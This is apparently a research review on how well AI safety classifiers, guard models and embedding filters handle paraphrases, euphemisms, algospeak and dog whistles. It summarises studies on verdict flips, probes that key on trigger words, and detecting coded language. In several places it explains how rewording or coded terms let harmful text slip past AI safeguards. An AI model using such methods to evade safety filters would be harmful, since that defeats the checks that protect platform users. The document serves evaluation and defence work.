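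But these guards may not have needed the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of them, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the request. The two results are compatible because Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge.

The placebo is still a valuable control because it changed 12.7% of the verdicts of one guard, gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, five independent trivial changes to a text would flip the verdict at least once about half the time. Pinneri and Louizos report no such control, so their flip rates may include some sensitivity to changes that no reader would notice.

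### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrase sets to train the guard models. Their method needs no human labels. The guard model scores an answer and its paraphrases, and the researchers use the spread of the scores to select sets for training. They calculate a common target $\hat{p}$ for each set and adjust the model to reduce the average distance between its scores and the target:

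$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Here $p_i$ is the score of paraphrase $i$. This is called an L1 loss because it uses absolute rather than squared differences, which keeps a single distant score from dominating. Training changes only a small set of added weights and fits on one graphics card.

The training target matters more than the loss function. Suppose a model gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.97. Their mean is 0.504, so training towards the mean would teach the model to pass all five, although it had labelled three of them unsafe. The median, 0.30, is less sensitive to the two high scores, but it reflects the majority label, which will usually be safe if most texts in the data score as safe.

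Both targets pushed scores towards "safe". Some models no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe, so that group had no answers left to flip. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set with human safety labels, fell slightly on average.

The researchers' own target takes account of skew, meaning a longer tail on one side of the scores. They convert the scores to logits and calculate skew from the quartiles:

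$$\text{skew} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

$Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the logits lie. In the example, the quartiles are −1.39, −0.85 and 2.94, and the skew is 0.75. A positive skew means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so the method targets the lower quartile, which in the example corresponds to a score of 0.20. If the logits are roughly symmetric, it targets the 40th percentile, slightly below the median.

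When a few paraphrases score as much less safe than the rest, the method uses the upper quartile of the scores as the training target. For safety scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the target is 0.70, higher than both the mean (0.49) and the median (0.60). The rule is not always the more cautious choice, and here it would train the model to ignore two low scores that might be right. The main evidence for the rule is the BeaverTails result, where average accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points for the larger models and 1.5 for the smaller ones.

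Averaged over the three score groups, the reported flip rate of the larger Llama Guard fell from 44.5% to 24.7% after training, although the trained model's figures for the three groups average 27.8%. A bigger problem is that answers can move between groups, which changes the average even if no verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos demonstrate this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number. This pulls scores towards 0.5 without changing any verdict at the 0.5 threshold. On the larger ShieldGemma, it cut the average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%.

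Dividing the answers only at 0.5 avoids this problem and shows smaller gains.

| Guard model | First scored unsafe: flipped before training | After | First scored safe: flipped before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
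| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

After training, unsafe verdicts became more stable in every model, but safe verdicts became less stable in five of the six. Since safe answers are far more common, even a small loss of stability among them can produce many new alarms. The comparison is imperfect because training moves some answers across the threshold, so each group contains different answers before and after.

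Results were mixed on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six models, but flips among confidently safe answers rose in three. In the larger Granite Guardian, the rate for confidently safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

A guard model can also score rewordings consistently without being accurate. The larger ShieldGemma classified 47.7% of the BeaverTails answers correctly before consistency training and 49.1% after. If a model misses a veiled threat in every wording, its scores already agree, so consistency training does not correct the error.

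### Same wording pattern, new meaning

A filter may classify a text correctly because of phrasing that harmful texts happen to share. Experimenters can test for this by keeping the phrasing and removing the harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on probes, which are also one of the proposed repairs for embedding filters.

One study used seven language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last layer's vector for each prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but the classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

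For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers estimate how common each word or sequence is in harmful and in harmless prompts, then combine the probabilities as if they were independent. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts in these datasets so well that a high score is weak evidence that a probe recognises harm. This does not show that the probes use the same words as naive Bayes.

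To test that more directly, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts to break up the instruction pattern. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless examples. Every prompt in the last two columns is harmless, so accuracy there is the share the probe correctly classified as harmless.

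| Model | Source of harmful prompts | Original test | Harmless content, same pattern | Harmless content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
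| Qwen2.5, 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Gemma probe flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the AdvBench pattern. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the support vector machine on these prompts, flagging roughly 70% to 77%. Individual words also affected the results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which use alarming words in innocent ways.

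Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned to detect instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harm. There is good evidence that these probes relied heavily on such cues, but the experiment has two weaknesses.

GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals. One example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a reader could take for a misspelling of something suspicious. Some of the cleaned prompts may therefore still have resembled harmful ones in their wording as well as their pattern.

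The recovery after rewording is also ambiguous. The probes passed most of the harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections, so they may pass almost any text unlike the harmful training prompts. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have tested this. If the probes passed those too, the recovery would reflect a tendency to pass unfamiliar text, whether harmful or not.

The results also cannot show that the vectors lack information about harm. The harmless training prompts were general instructions that mostly differed from the harmful ones in form, so a probe could separate the two in training without using the content. A fairer test would add cleaned prompts to the training set as harmless examples, then evaluate the probe on new pairs of harmful and cleaned prompts.

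Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models whether prompts were malicious. The models recognised 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts and accepted nearly all the ordinary instructions as harmless. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harm. But they report no such results for the cleaned prompts, so the models may have relied on some of the same patterns.

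Probes can also fail when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe for honesty had an AUC of almost 1 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. This probe tested for honesty, not harm, but the result shows that a probe can depend closely on the phrasing of its training texts.

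### Paraphrases that soften the text

Paraphrase tests depend on the reworded text being as harmful as the original. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, found that an automatic paraphraser can make offensive text much milder even when given no instruction about tone. They collected 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs or other sensitive expressions and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests.

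Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample drawn from 1,250 pairs, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. They used four levels: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. Paraphrasing lowered derogatory sentences by 0.87 levels on average and taboo ones by 1.7, and only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo.

Inconsistent ratings probably explain little of the fall. A sentence at the top of the scale can only move down, so inconsistency could cause some of it, but formal sentences, which can only move up, rose by just 0.16 levels.

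A milder tone does not always mean less harm, though. If a paraphraser changes "They sacked fifty idiots" to "They dismissed fifty employees", the insult disappears, but the sentence still reports that people lost their jobs. A filter for messages about dismissals should therefore flag both versions, while a filter for insults should flag only the first. Ferrara and colleagues measured how offensive the language was, so their results cannot show how often the harmful claim or request disappeared.

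*Guarding the Meaning* generated its paraphrases with an instruction to keep the same tone, which gave some protection against softening. But the paraphrases were then checked for having the same meaning regardless of style, so a softened one could still pass. One answer called for people with intellectual disabilities to be kept apart from society, and the larger Llama Guard scored it 0.26. A paraphrase added that this was for their own protection and scored 0.87. The idea is still objectionable, but the added justification changes what the sentence claims.

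The automatic check was also unreliable. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on STS-B, counting two sentences as equivalent if people had rated their similarity at least 4 out of 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met that standard. When they kept only its most confident decisions, 92% of the accepted pairs met the standard, but the check found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

The check may do better on real paraphrases than on the STS-B pairs, because most real paraphrases are probably faithful, while only about a quarter of the STS-B pairs were equivalent. It accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. If 80% of paraphrases were faithful and the same rates applied, about 96% of the accepted ones would be faithful. But with ten accepted paraphrases per answer, about a third of answers would still have at least one unfaithful paraphrase, and one is enough to count as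 a flip.

Language models may also be poor at detecting softened wording. Ferrara and colleagues had six models rate the sentences that the linguists had rated. Qwen2.5's ratings of taboo sentences fell by only 0.6 levels after paraphrasing, about a third of the drop in the linguists' ratings.

To reduce the risk of softening a comment, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) told its paraphraser to keep the comment as polite or rude as it was, although an instruction cannot guarantee the result. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) compared automatic verdicts with human ones. Rewriting chatbot answers as stories led several automatic safety judges to pass more unsafe answers but hardly changed human judgments, so softening is unlikely to explain the automatic judges' errors.

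Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests into four other forms. They made three of the forms with machine translation tools that do not refuse, instead of language models, because a safety-trained model may refuse harmful text or distort it. Depending on the chatbot, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

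Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times in two chatbots and got no new unsafe answers. Excluding rewordings that had lost the original intent also changed little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer from 27.8% to 25.9%. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), 25.4% of prompt sets with both legitimate and harmful uses got a mix of safe and unsafe answers across five paraphrases. Both studies tested chatbots, not filters, but Zhou and colleagues show that wording can matter even after checks for random variation and changed intent.

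### The missing test on frozen sentence embeddings

Neither *Guarding the Meaning* nor *False Sense of Security* tested a classifier on frozen sentence embeddings. The result that applies most directly to such classifiers is the problem Wang and colleagues found in the training data. If harmful and harmless examples differ in phrasing, a classifier can learn the phrasing whether its vectors come from a large language model or a small embedding model.

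The flip rates of guard models apply less well to embedding filters. Contrastive training moves the embeddings of paraphrases closer together, so an embedding filter could be steadier than a guard model when the rewording is literal. But high similarity does not guarantee the same verdict, because a classifier with a long weight vector can put two close paraphrases on opposite sides of its threshold.

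Rewording affects embedding models on ordinary tasks. *PTEB* (2025) had language models paraphrase the texts of 20 test datasets, and the embedding models' average score fell on 18 of them. Short texts seemed more vulnerable than long ones, perhaps because each word has more influence on the vector. These tests did not measure harm detection, and an embedding model could become less accurate at search or similarity without moving harmful texts across a filter's boundary.

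*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested its own embedding-based detector and four others on paraphrases designed to make harmful prompts look harmless. On one dataset, its detector did best and three of the others failed. But the attack chose different paraphrases for each detector, so the results describe deliberate evasion. Also, no one checked by hand whether the paraphrased prompts were as harmful as the originals.

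Rewording can weaken a harmful request. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), after deliberate rewording, 16.1% of the harmful prompts got past a stage that compares them with stored examples, but only 1.4% produced a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts.

A better experiment would start with harmful requests and ask people to write a plain paraphrase and a euphemistic version of each. Other people would rate how harmful each version was without knowing which was the original. The experimenters would also write harmless texts with the same phrasing and add a trivial spacing change as a control. They would run all the versions through classifiers built on several frozen embedding models, with thresholds set beforehand on other data. Separate results for paraphrases and euphemisms would show whether the classifiers fail on any new wording or only on indirect wording.

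Such a test would not need to be very large. Suppose a filter catches 360 of 400 original requests and 320 of their paraphrases, missing 60 paraphrases whose originals it caught and catching 20 whose originals it missed. Its recall is 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points.

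## Euphemisms and coded words in online posts

Social media users reword their own posts, as researchers or language models reworded texts in the rewording experiments. Many replace words they expect a moderation system to penalise, writing "panini" for "pandemic" or "unalive" for "kill". This is called algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak". Users often have to guess at the rules, so some algospeak avoids penalties that don't exist. Hate groups use coded words, but so do people who talk about abuse or illness to support one another.

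### Why word lists and frozen models age

*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) states that as soon as a platform bans a word, users notice and invent a substitute. The substitute is hard to ban because it is often an ordinary word. A filter that blocks "pot" to stop talk of marijuana also blocks recipes that mention a cooking pot. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the constant replacement of euphemisms to a treadmill.

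A list of coded words goes out of date even if a group replaces the words slowly. If the group replaces 5% of them each month, a list that was complete in January covers $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of the words in use a year later. Abandoned words can also cause false alarms if they stay on the list after people have returned to using them only in their innocent sense.

A frozen embedding model becomes outdated more slowly, because the surrounding words can still reveal what a new expression means. But the operator must retrain the model for it to learn the expression itself. Retraining changes all the vectors, so the operator must then re-embed every stored example and refit the classifier.

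People also use coded words for reasons other than moderation. Zhu and colleagues point out that slang may be the normal name for something within a forum. In a group that discusses drug experiences, someone who always used the formal name might look like an undercover police officer.

### Finding a coded word and finding its meaning

A moderator who suspects coded language may want to know which words a community uses in a hidden sense, whether a particular post uses a word that way, or what the word stands for. Researchers use different methods for each task, and a method that works for one may not work for another. In the earlier "window seat" example, the mention of a strike suggests that the phrase has a hidden meaning but does not show whether it means dismissal, demotion or a pay cut.

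Zhu and colleagues call finding coded words "euphemism detection" and working out what they mean "euphemism identification". Deciding whether a particular use of a word is coded is a form of word-sense disambiguation, the task of determining which of a word's senses applies. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used large language models to do this for dog whistles and collected 16,550 high-confidence examples of coded use.

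A harm filter mainly has to judge particular uses of a word. Detection and identification usually happen beforehand, on a large collection of posts, and give the filter's developers words to look for.

### From known words to candidate euphemisms

Zhu and colleagues' method starts with a collection of posts and a list of target words, such as the formal names of drugs. It needs no labelled posts or known euphemisms. It uses a masked language model, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. The researchers used BERT and first trained it further on the posts so that it learned how the forum's members write.

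The program finds every sentence that contains a target word and hides that word. Many of these sentences give little clue to the hidden word. For example, "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about jobs, gold or a missing person. So the program keeps a sentence only if at least one target word is among BERT's five most likely words for the gap.

BERT then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability for each remaining gap. The program adds up each word's probabilities and ranks the words by the total:

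$$w_c = \sum_{m} h_{c,m}$$

Here $h_{c,m}$ is the probability of word $c$ in masked sentence $m$.

Suppose colleagues on a workplace forum say "watered" when they mean "dismissed", the target word. The masked sentences are "They ___ fifty people, and the union called a strike", "The firm ___ her without severance pay", and "They ___ fifty people on Monday". BERT gives "watered" probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0 in these sentences, and gives "invited" 0, 0 and 0.20. If all three sentences counted, "invited" would rank higher, with a total of 0.20 against 0.05. But the third sentence fits so many verbs that "dismissed" is not among the five likeliest, so the filter removes that sentence and "watered" ranks first of the two.

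The method can only propose words in BERT's vocabulary, so it cannot find phrases such as "window seat" or newly invented spellings that BERT splits into pieces.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on posts about drugs, weapons and sexuality, written in 2018 or earlier. They checked its results against published slang lists, including one from the US Drug Enforcement Administration for the drug posts. The table gives the share of the highest-ranked candidates that were on the lists. Word2Vec, the older comparison method, gives each word one fixed vector and selects the words most similar to the target words.

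| Topic | Posts | Word2Vec, top 20 | Without sentence filter, top 20 | Full method, top 20 | Full method, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 10% | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 30% | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 5% | 40% | 40% | 19% |

The true precision is probably higher than measured, because slang lists are incomplete. The researchers checked ten drug candidates that had been counted as wrong and judged only five to be wrong. They could not measure recall, because a listed word may never appear in the posts in its coded sense.

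These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't carry over well to hate speech, where a preliminary test produced many false matches. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a drug euphemism has a specific meaning, whereas people on the forum used slurs interchangeably with general swear words.

### Working out what a word stands for

To identify a euphemism's meaning, Zhu and colleagues again hid the target words, but used each hidden word as a label. A sentence that had contained "marijuana" became a training example with the label "marijuana". They call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the text itself.

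The method uses two classifiers. The first predicts whether a sentence with a hidden word is about the topic. Its off-topic examples were random sentences with a random word hidden, and it was 90.1% accurate on new sentences. The second, a logistic regression on word counts, predicts which target word is missing. For the drug posts, it picked the correct word out of 33 in 24% of new sentences, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

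For a word such as "pot", the program collects every sentence that contains it, hides the word, and discards the sentences that seem to be about something else, such as cooking. It then predicts a target word from each remaining sentence and takes the most frequent prediction as its best guess.

Hu and colleagues later tested other methods on the same three topics. Their own system adds pictures and a spoken recording of each word, because a euphemism may look or sound like the thing it stands for. The table shows how often each method's first guess was right.

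| Method | Drugs | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| Word2Vec | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| BERT, trained for the task | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 17% | 42% |
| Text, pictures and speech | 32% | 48% | 50% |

Hu and colleagues report that their system outperforms large language models, but GPT-3.5 did slightly better in the drug category. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Even the best method in the table was wrong at least half the time, so a moderator would have to check its guesses.

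### What many posts reveal that one does not

A filter based on sentence embeddings judges each post separately. If a coded message also makes sense when read innocently, its text may contain no evidence of the hidden meaning that the filter can use. A collection of posts contains more evidence, because a word with a hidden meaning repeatedly appears alongside words it doesn't usually appear with.

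Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a group uses "window seat" as a code. In each post that contains the phrase, the surrounding words are twice as likely if the phrase is a code as if it refers to seats. One such post raises the chance to about 1 in 500. Ten independent posts multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which raises the chance to about 1 in 2, and twenty raise it above 99.9%. In practice, the evidence would grow more slowly, because posts from the same conversation share many of their clues.

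Word2Vec learns from many posts but gives "pot" only one vector, which combines its cooking and marijuana meanings. If 95% of the uses are about cooking, they largely determine the vector. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by selecting informative sentences before combining them.

Their results also show the limits of adding more posts. The drug classifier was right for 24% of single sentences. If its errors were independent and spread evenly over the other 32 answers, each wrong answer would get only 2.4% of the votes, and the right answer would almost always win after a few hundred sentences. But the first guess was right for only 20% of the drug euphemisms. The 24% and 20% aren't fully comparable, because common drug names count for more in the 24%. Still, the errors must be systematic, probably because different drugs appear in very similar sentences, so adding more sentences of the same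 kind would not correct them.

This advantage comes from examining many posts, regardless of the model. A guard model that reads one post at a time lacks this evidence, just as an embedding filter does. Even when many posts prove that "window seat" is a code, a single message containing the phrase can remain ambiguous.

### Searching for new dog whistles

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program can use known dog whistles to find unknown ones. Each method was given a collection of posts and about a fifth of the dog whistles in it, and had to find the rest. For two of the three collections, the answer key was the list of about 340 dog whistles from *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, the paper whose template test of Perspective was described earlier.

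The collections were 16,000 Reddit posts from Kruk and colleagues' dataset, each containing a dog whistle; about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform where hate speech is common; and 7 million tweets. The researchers call the tweets a realistic case, but they deliberately included 1 million that contained a listed expression.

Word2Vec's best precision in finding dog whistles was 1.6% on Gab, 3.0% on Twitter and 5.5% on the Reddit data, where every post contained a dog whistle. In each of these runs, it found fewer than one in ten of the dog whistles. A version of Zhu and colleagues' masked-word method had a precision of 0.14% on Gab, or about one correct proposal in 700, which fits their own warning about hate speech.

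Sasse and colleagues then built EarShot, a system that uses sentence embeddings only to search for posts. It embeds every post with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and, for each post containing a known dog whistle, finds the nearest neighbour. In one version, a language model reads the neighbours and lists any dog whistles in them. In a cheaper version, a classifier or language model first discards irrelevant posts, and a keyword extractor picks candidate terms from the rest.

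EarShot improved the score by 2 to 20 points out of 100, depending on the collection. The score is a form of F1 that gives precision more weight to reduce the work for human reviewers. Word2Vec scored below 6 on every collection, so even a 20-point gain leaves much room for improvement.

Some versions of EarShot discard every post that an ordinary hate speech classifier labels harmless. This reduces the computation needed for the search, but it may remove posts in which a coded word hides the hostility. The test words came from existing collections, so they may have been in the language models' training data. Newly coined words could be harder to find.

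### Eleven ways to encode a meaning

New coded words often hide their meaning in the same ways as earlier ones. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) therefore classified coded expressions by how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it, regardless of topic or motive. They alternated between existing research and samples of posts until a new sample of 300 posts required no further classes. The final classification has 11 classes, divided into 33 narrower mechanisms.

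The researchers then collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators read every post and marked any coded expressions before assigning a mechanism. They agreed well on which posts were coded (kappa = 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After resolving their disagreements, they labeled 44.8% of the posts as containing coded language.

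The examples below are new ones for the harmless message that someone has lost a job. A post can count in several classes.

| Mechanism | Example | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "f1red" | 151 |
| Similar sound | "phired" | 331 |
| Abbreviation | "RIF", for "reduction in force" | 240 |
| Cipher or other fixed rule | "derif", which is "fired" backwards | 63 |
| New meaning for an existing word or sign | "given a window seat" | 128 |
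| Word-building | "funemployed", from "fun" and "unemployed" | 56 |
| Nickname for a person or organisation | "Red Tie has fired her", about a particular director | 29 |
| Indirect description, including euphemism | "let go" | 135 |
| Metaphor or association | "The axe fell" | 45 |
| Emoji or symbol | A picture of a cardboard box | 72 |
| Another language or script | "entlassen", German for "dismissed" | 10 |

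Of the coded posts, 37% used similar sounds and only 15% used indirect descriptions. Overall scores on this dataset therefore depend heavily on disguised spelling and abbreviations, and may be a poor measure of how well a method recognises euphemisms.

Firoozfar and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether a post contains coded language. The three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each received instructions and four examples, with or without a description of the mechanisms. The F1 here is the average of the F1 for coded posts and the F1 for all other posts.

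| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec similarity to known coded words | 51.5% | 0.509 |
| Network of words with similar vectors | 58.6% | 0.564 |
| Trained classifier on short letter sequences | 68.4% | 0.667 |
| Trained classifier on word counts | 68.1% | 0.677 |
| Language models without the classes | 78.5% to 82.2% | 0.771 to 0.816 |
| Language models with the new classes | 82.8% to 84.3% | 0.822 to 0.839 |

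Word2Vec was less accurate than labeling every post uncoded, which would have been 55.2% accurate. It caught 69% of the coded posts but also flagged 63% of the uncoded ones. Without the classes, GPT-5.4 caught fewer of the coded posts (60%) but flagged only 7% of the uncoded ones.

The Word2Vec method that Firoozfar and colleagues used gives each word the same vector whatever sentence it appears in, and it had no labelled posts to learn from. They did not train a classifier on modern sentence embeddings, so the gap does not show how well such a filter would do compared with language models.

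The researchers tested the trained classifiers fairly on unfamiliar vocabulary by keeping all posts collected with the same keyword together, in either the training set or the test set. A classifier therefore could not succeed just by memorising a coded word, and the 68% accuracy shows how little the remaining vocabulary helped.

### How much the list of mechanisms helps

With the new classes in its instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 77% of the coded posts instead of 60%, missing about 204 instead of 356. Its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 10%, which meant it wrongly flagged about 110 uncoded posts instead of 74. Most of the improvement came from Bluesky, where its F1 rose from 0.746 to 0.880, compared with a rise from 0.782 to 0.820 on TikTok. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved much less, with its overall F1 rising from 0.816 to 0.830.

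Giving a model a list of mechanisms doesn't always help. Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older classifications, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with none. They attribute the difference to coverage, since a narrow list may lead a model to overlook anything that isn't on it.

They tested this by removing one class at a time from the instructions. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points each time, and they conclude that each class contributes useful guidance, but the results don't quite support this. Removing the class for other languages lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts, although only 10 posts used that mechanism. Most of the loss must come from other kinds of posts, which suggests that GPT-5.4 is sensitive to changes in its instructions generally.

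Even with the full list, GPT-5.4 still missed 24% of the posts with an indirect description and 29% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. These two kinds of coding are closer than misspellings to the euphemisms and coded words that worry operators of embedding filters. The model was also worse at locating the coded expression than at flagging the post, finding 62% of the expressions with the classes and 48% without them.

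None of these scores measures harm, because the annotators marked coded language whatever its purpose. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that vulnerable people also use coded language to protect themselves. A platform that removed every coded post would silence some of the users its rules are supposed to protect. The researchers suggest using such a detector as a first screen, after which other models or people judge intent, context and possible harm.

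The 44.8% is also not an estimate of how common coded language is, because Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately added posts containing likely coded terms or related phrases to a random sample. This gave them enough examples to study, but it may have skewed the sample towards mechanisms that earlier researchers had already identified.

### A check on Chinese restaurant reviews

Coded language was far rarer when researchers read a collection without first searching for suspicious terms. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps, some of which seem friendly but hide complaints. In the title's example, the Chinese for "not tasty", spoken quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper eat". The researchers read 5,391 reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%.

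To get more examples, they built a dictionary of coded expressions, searched a larger collection for them, added any new ones they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. The final dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. As with the TikTok and Bluesky posts, the search is more likely to find expressions that resemble known ones.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 for detecting coded reviews, 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, 92%, with a precision of 67%. Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.46.

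Gemini's precision of 67% would be much lower in ordinary traffic. Its figures imply that it caught 828 of the 900 coded reviews and wrongly flagged about 408 of the other 6,844, a false alarm rate of 6%. In 100,000 ordinary reviews, of which 0.35% are coded, it would catch 322 of the 350 coded ones and raise about 5,900 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right. The real figure could be higher if the false alarms came mostly from reviews that the dictionary search had picked out, which were more likely to look suspicious.

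Firoozfar and colleagues tested their own instructions on 800 of these reviews, about half of them coded, without adapting the classes to Chinese. The new classes again raised the F1 scores of all three models, from 0.708 to 0.807 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.496 to 0.672 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.443 to 0.567 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But GPT-5.4 still caught only 42% of the coded reviews, and DeepSeek V4 Flash only 26%.

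The instructions may be part of the reason, since they limited the models to expressions whose hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. Many of the Chinese expressions stand for harmless words such as "very" or "super", so a model that followed the instructions strictly would not count them. Wan and colleagues also use a narrower definition of coded language, which requires a deliberate disguise, such as a change of sound, spelling or symbol, and excludes dialect and jargon. Their benchmark is therefore a useful check on disguised wording in a second language, but it hardly tests euphemisms like "let go", whose meaning is clear to a fluent reader.

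## Retraining embedding models on implied meaning

Consistency training adjusts a guard model's scores. Developers of an embedding filter can try to change its vectors by retraining the embedding model on texts paired with written statements of their implied meaning. The earlier INLI experiment suggested that such pairs help with everyday conversation. Much of the research on this approach for hateful posts uses a single corpus.

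### Posts with their implications written out

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets that US hate groups and their followers posted between 2015 and 2017. They removed tweets with slurs, swear words or other signs of explicit hate, then asked three crowd workers to judge each of about 19,000 tweets. By majority vote, 933 tweets were explicitly hateful, 4,909 implicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful. All three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets they judged.

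Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes. Some classes were small, so ElSherief and colleagues added tweets that a classifier had picked out and posts from two other corpora, which the assistants also labelled. The table shows how much of each class came from these additions and how often the best classifier misclassified tweets in that class as harmless.

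| Class | What the posts do | Posts | Added later | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Celebrate a hate group, its power or its ideology | 1,269 | 7% | 36.3% |
| White grievance | Present the majority as the real victim of racism | 1,538 | 5% | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Link a group with crime, terrorism or false claims | 1,133 | 9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Imply that a group is worth less | 863 | 72% | 12.3% |
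| Irony | Demean a group through sarcasm or humour | 797 | 83% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Suggest that a group should lose rights or opportunities | 666 | 91% | 5.5% |

The three classes with the fewest misses consist mostly of added posts. ElSherief and colleagues warn that posts chosen by a classifier may be easier to classify, and that posts from other corpora contain cues a model can exploit. The results therefore don't show that veiled threats are easy for classifiers to detect.

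For each of the 6,346 implicit posts (80 of them outside the six classes), two annotators named the target and wrote a short statement of what the post implies, usually in the form "this group is" or "this group does" something. A model can then train on pairs of posts and statements instead of on labels alone.

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. A classifier based on word counts had an F1 of 64.4 out of 100 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. BERT, trained on the corpus, reached 68.9, or 70.4 with extra machine-translated examples. Google's Perspective, which was not trained on the corpus, scored 55.2. Adding facts from two knowledge bases did not help BERT. Of 100 missed tweets the researchers read, 15% contained coded symbols and 17% contained idiomatic or colloquial phrasing.

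### Pulling a post towards its implication

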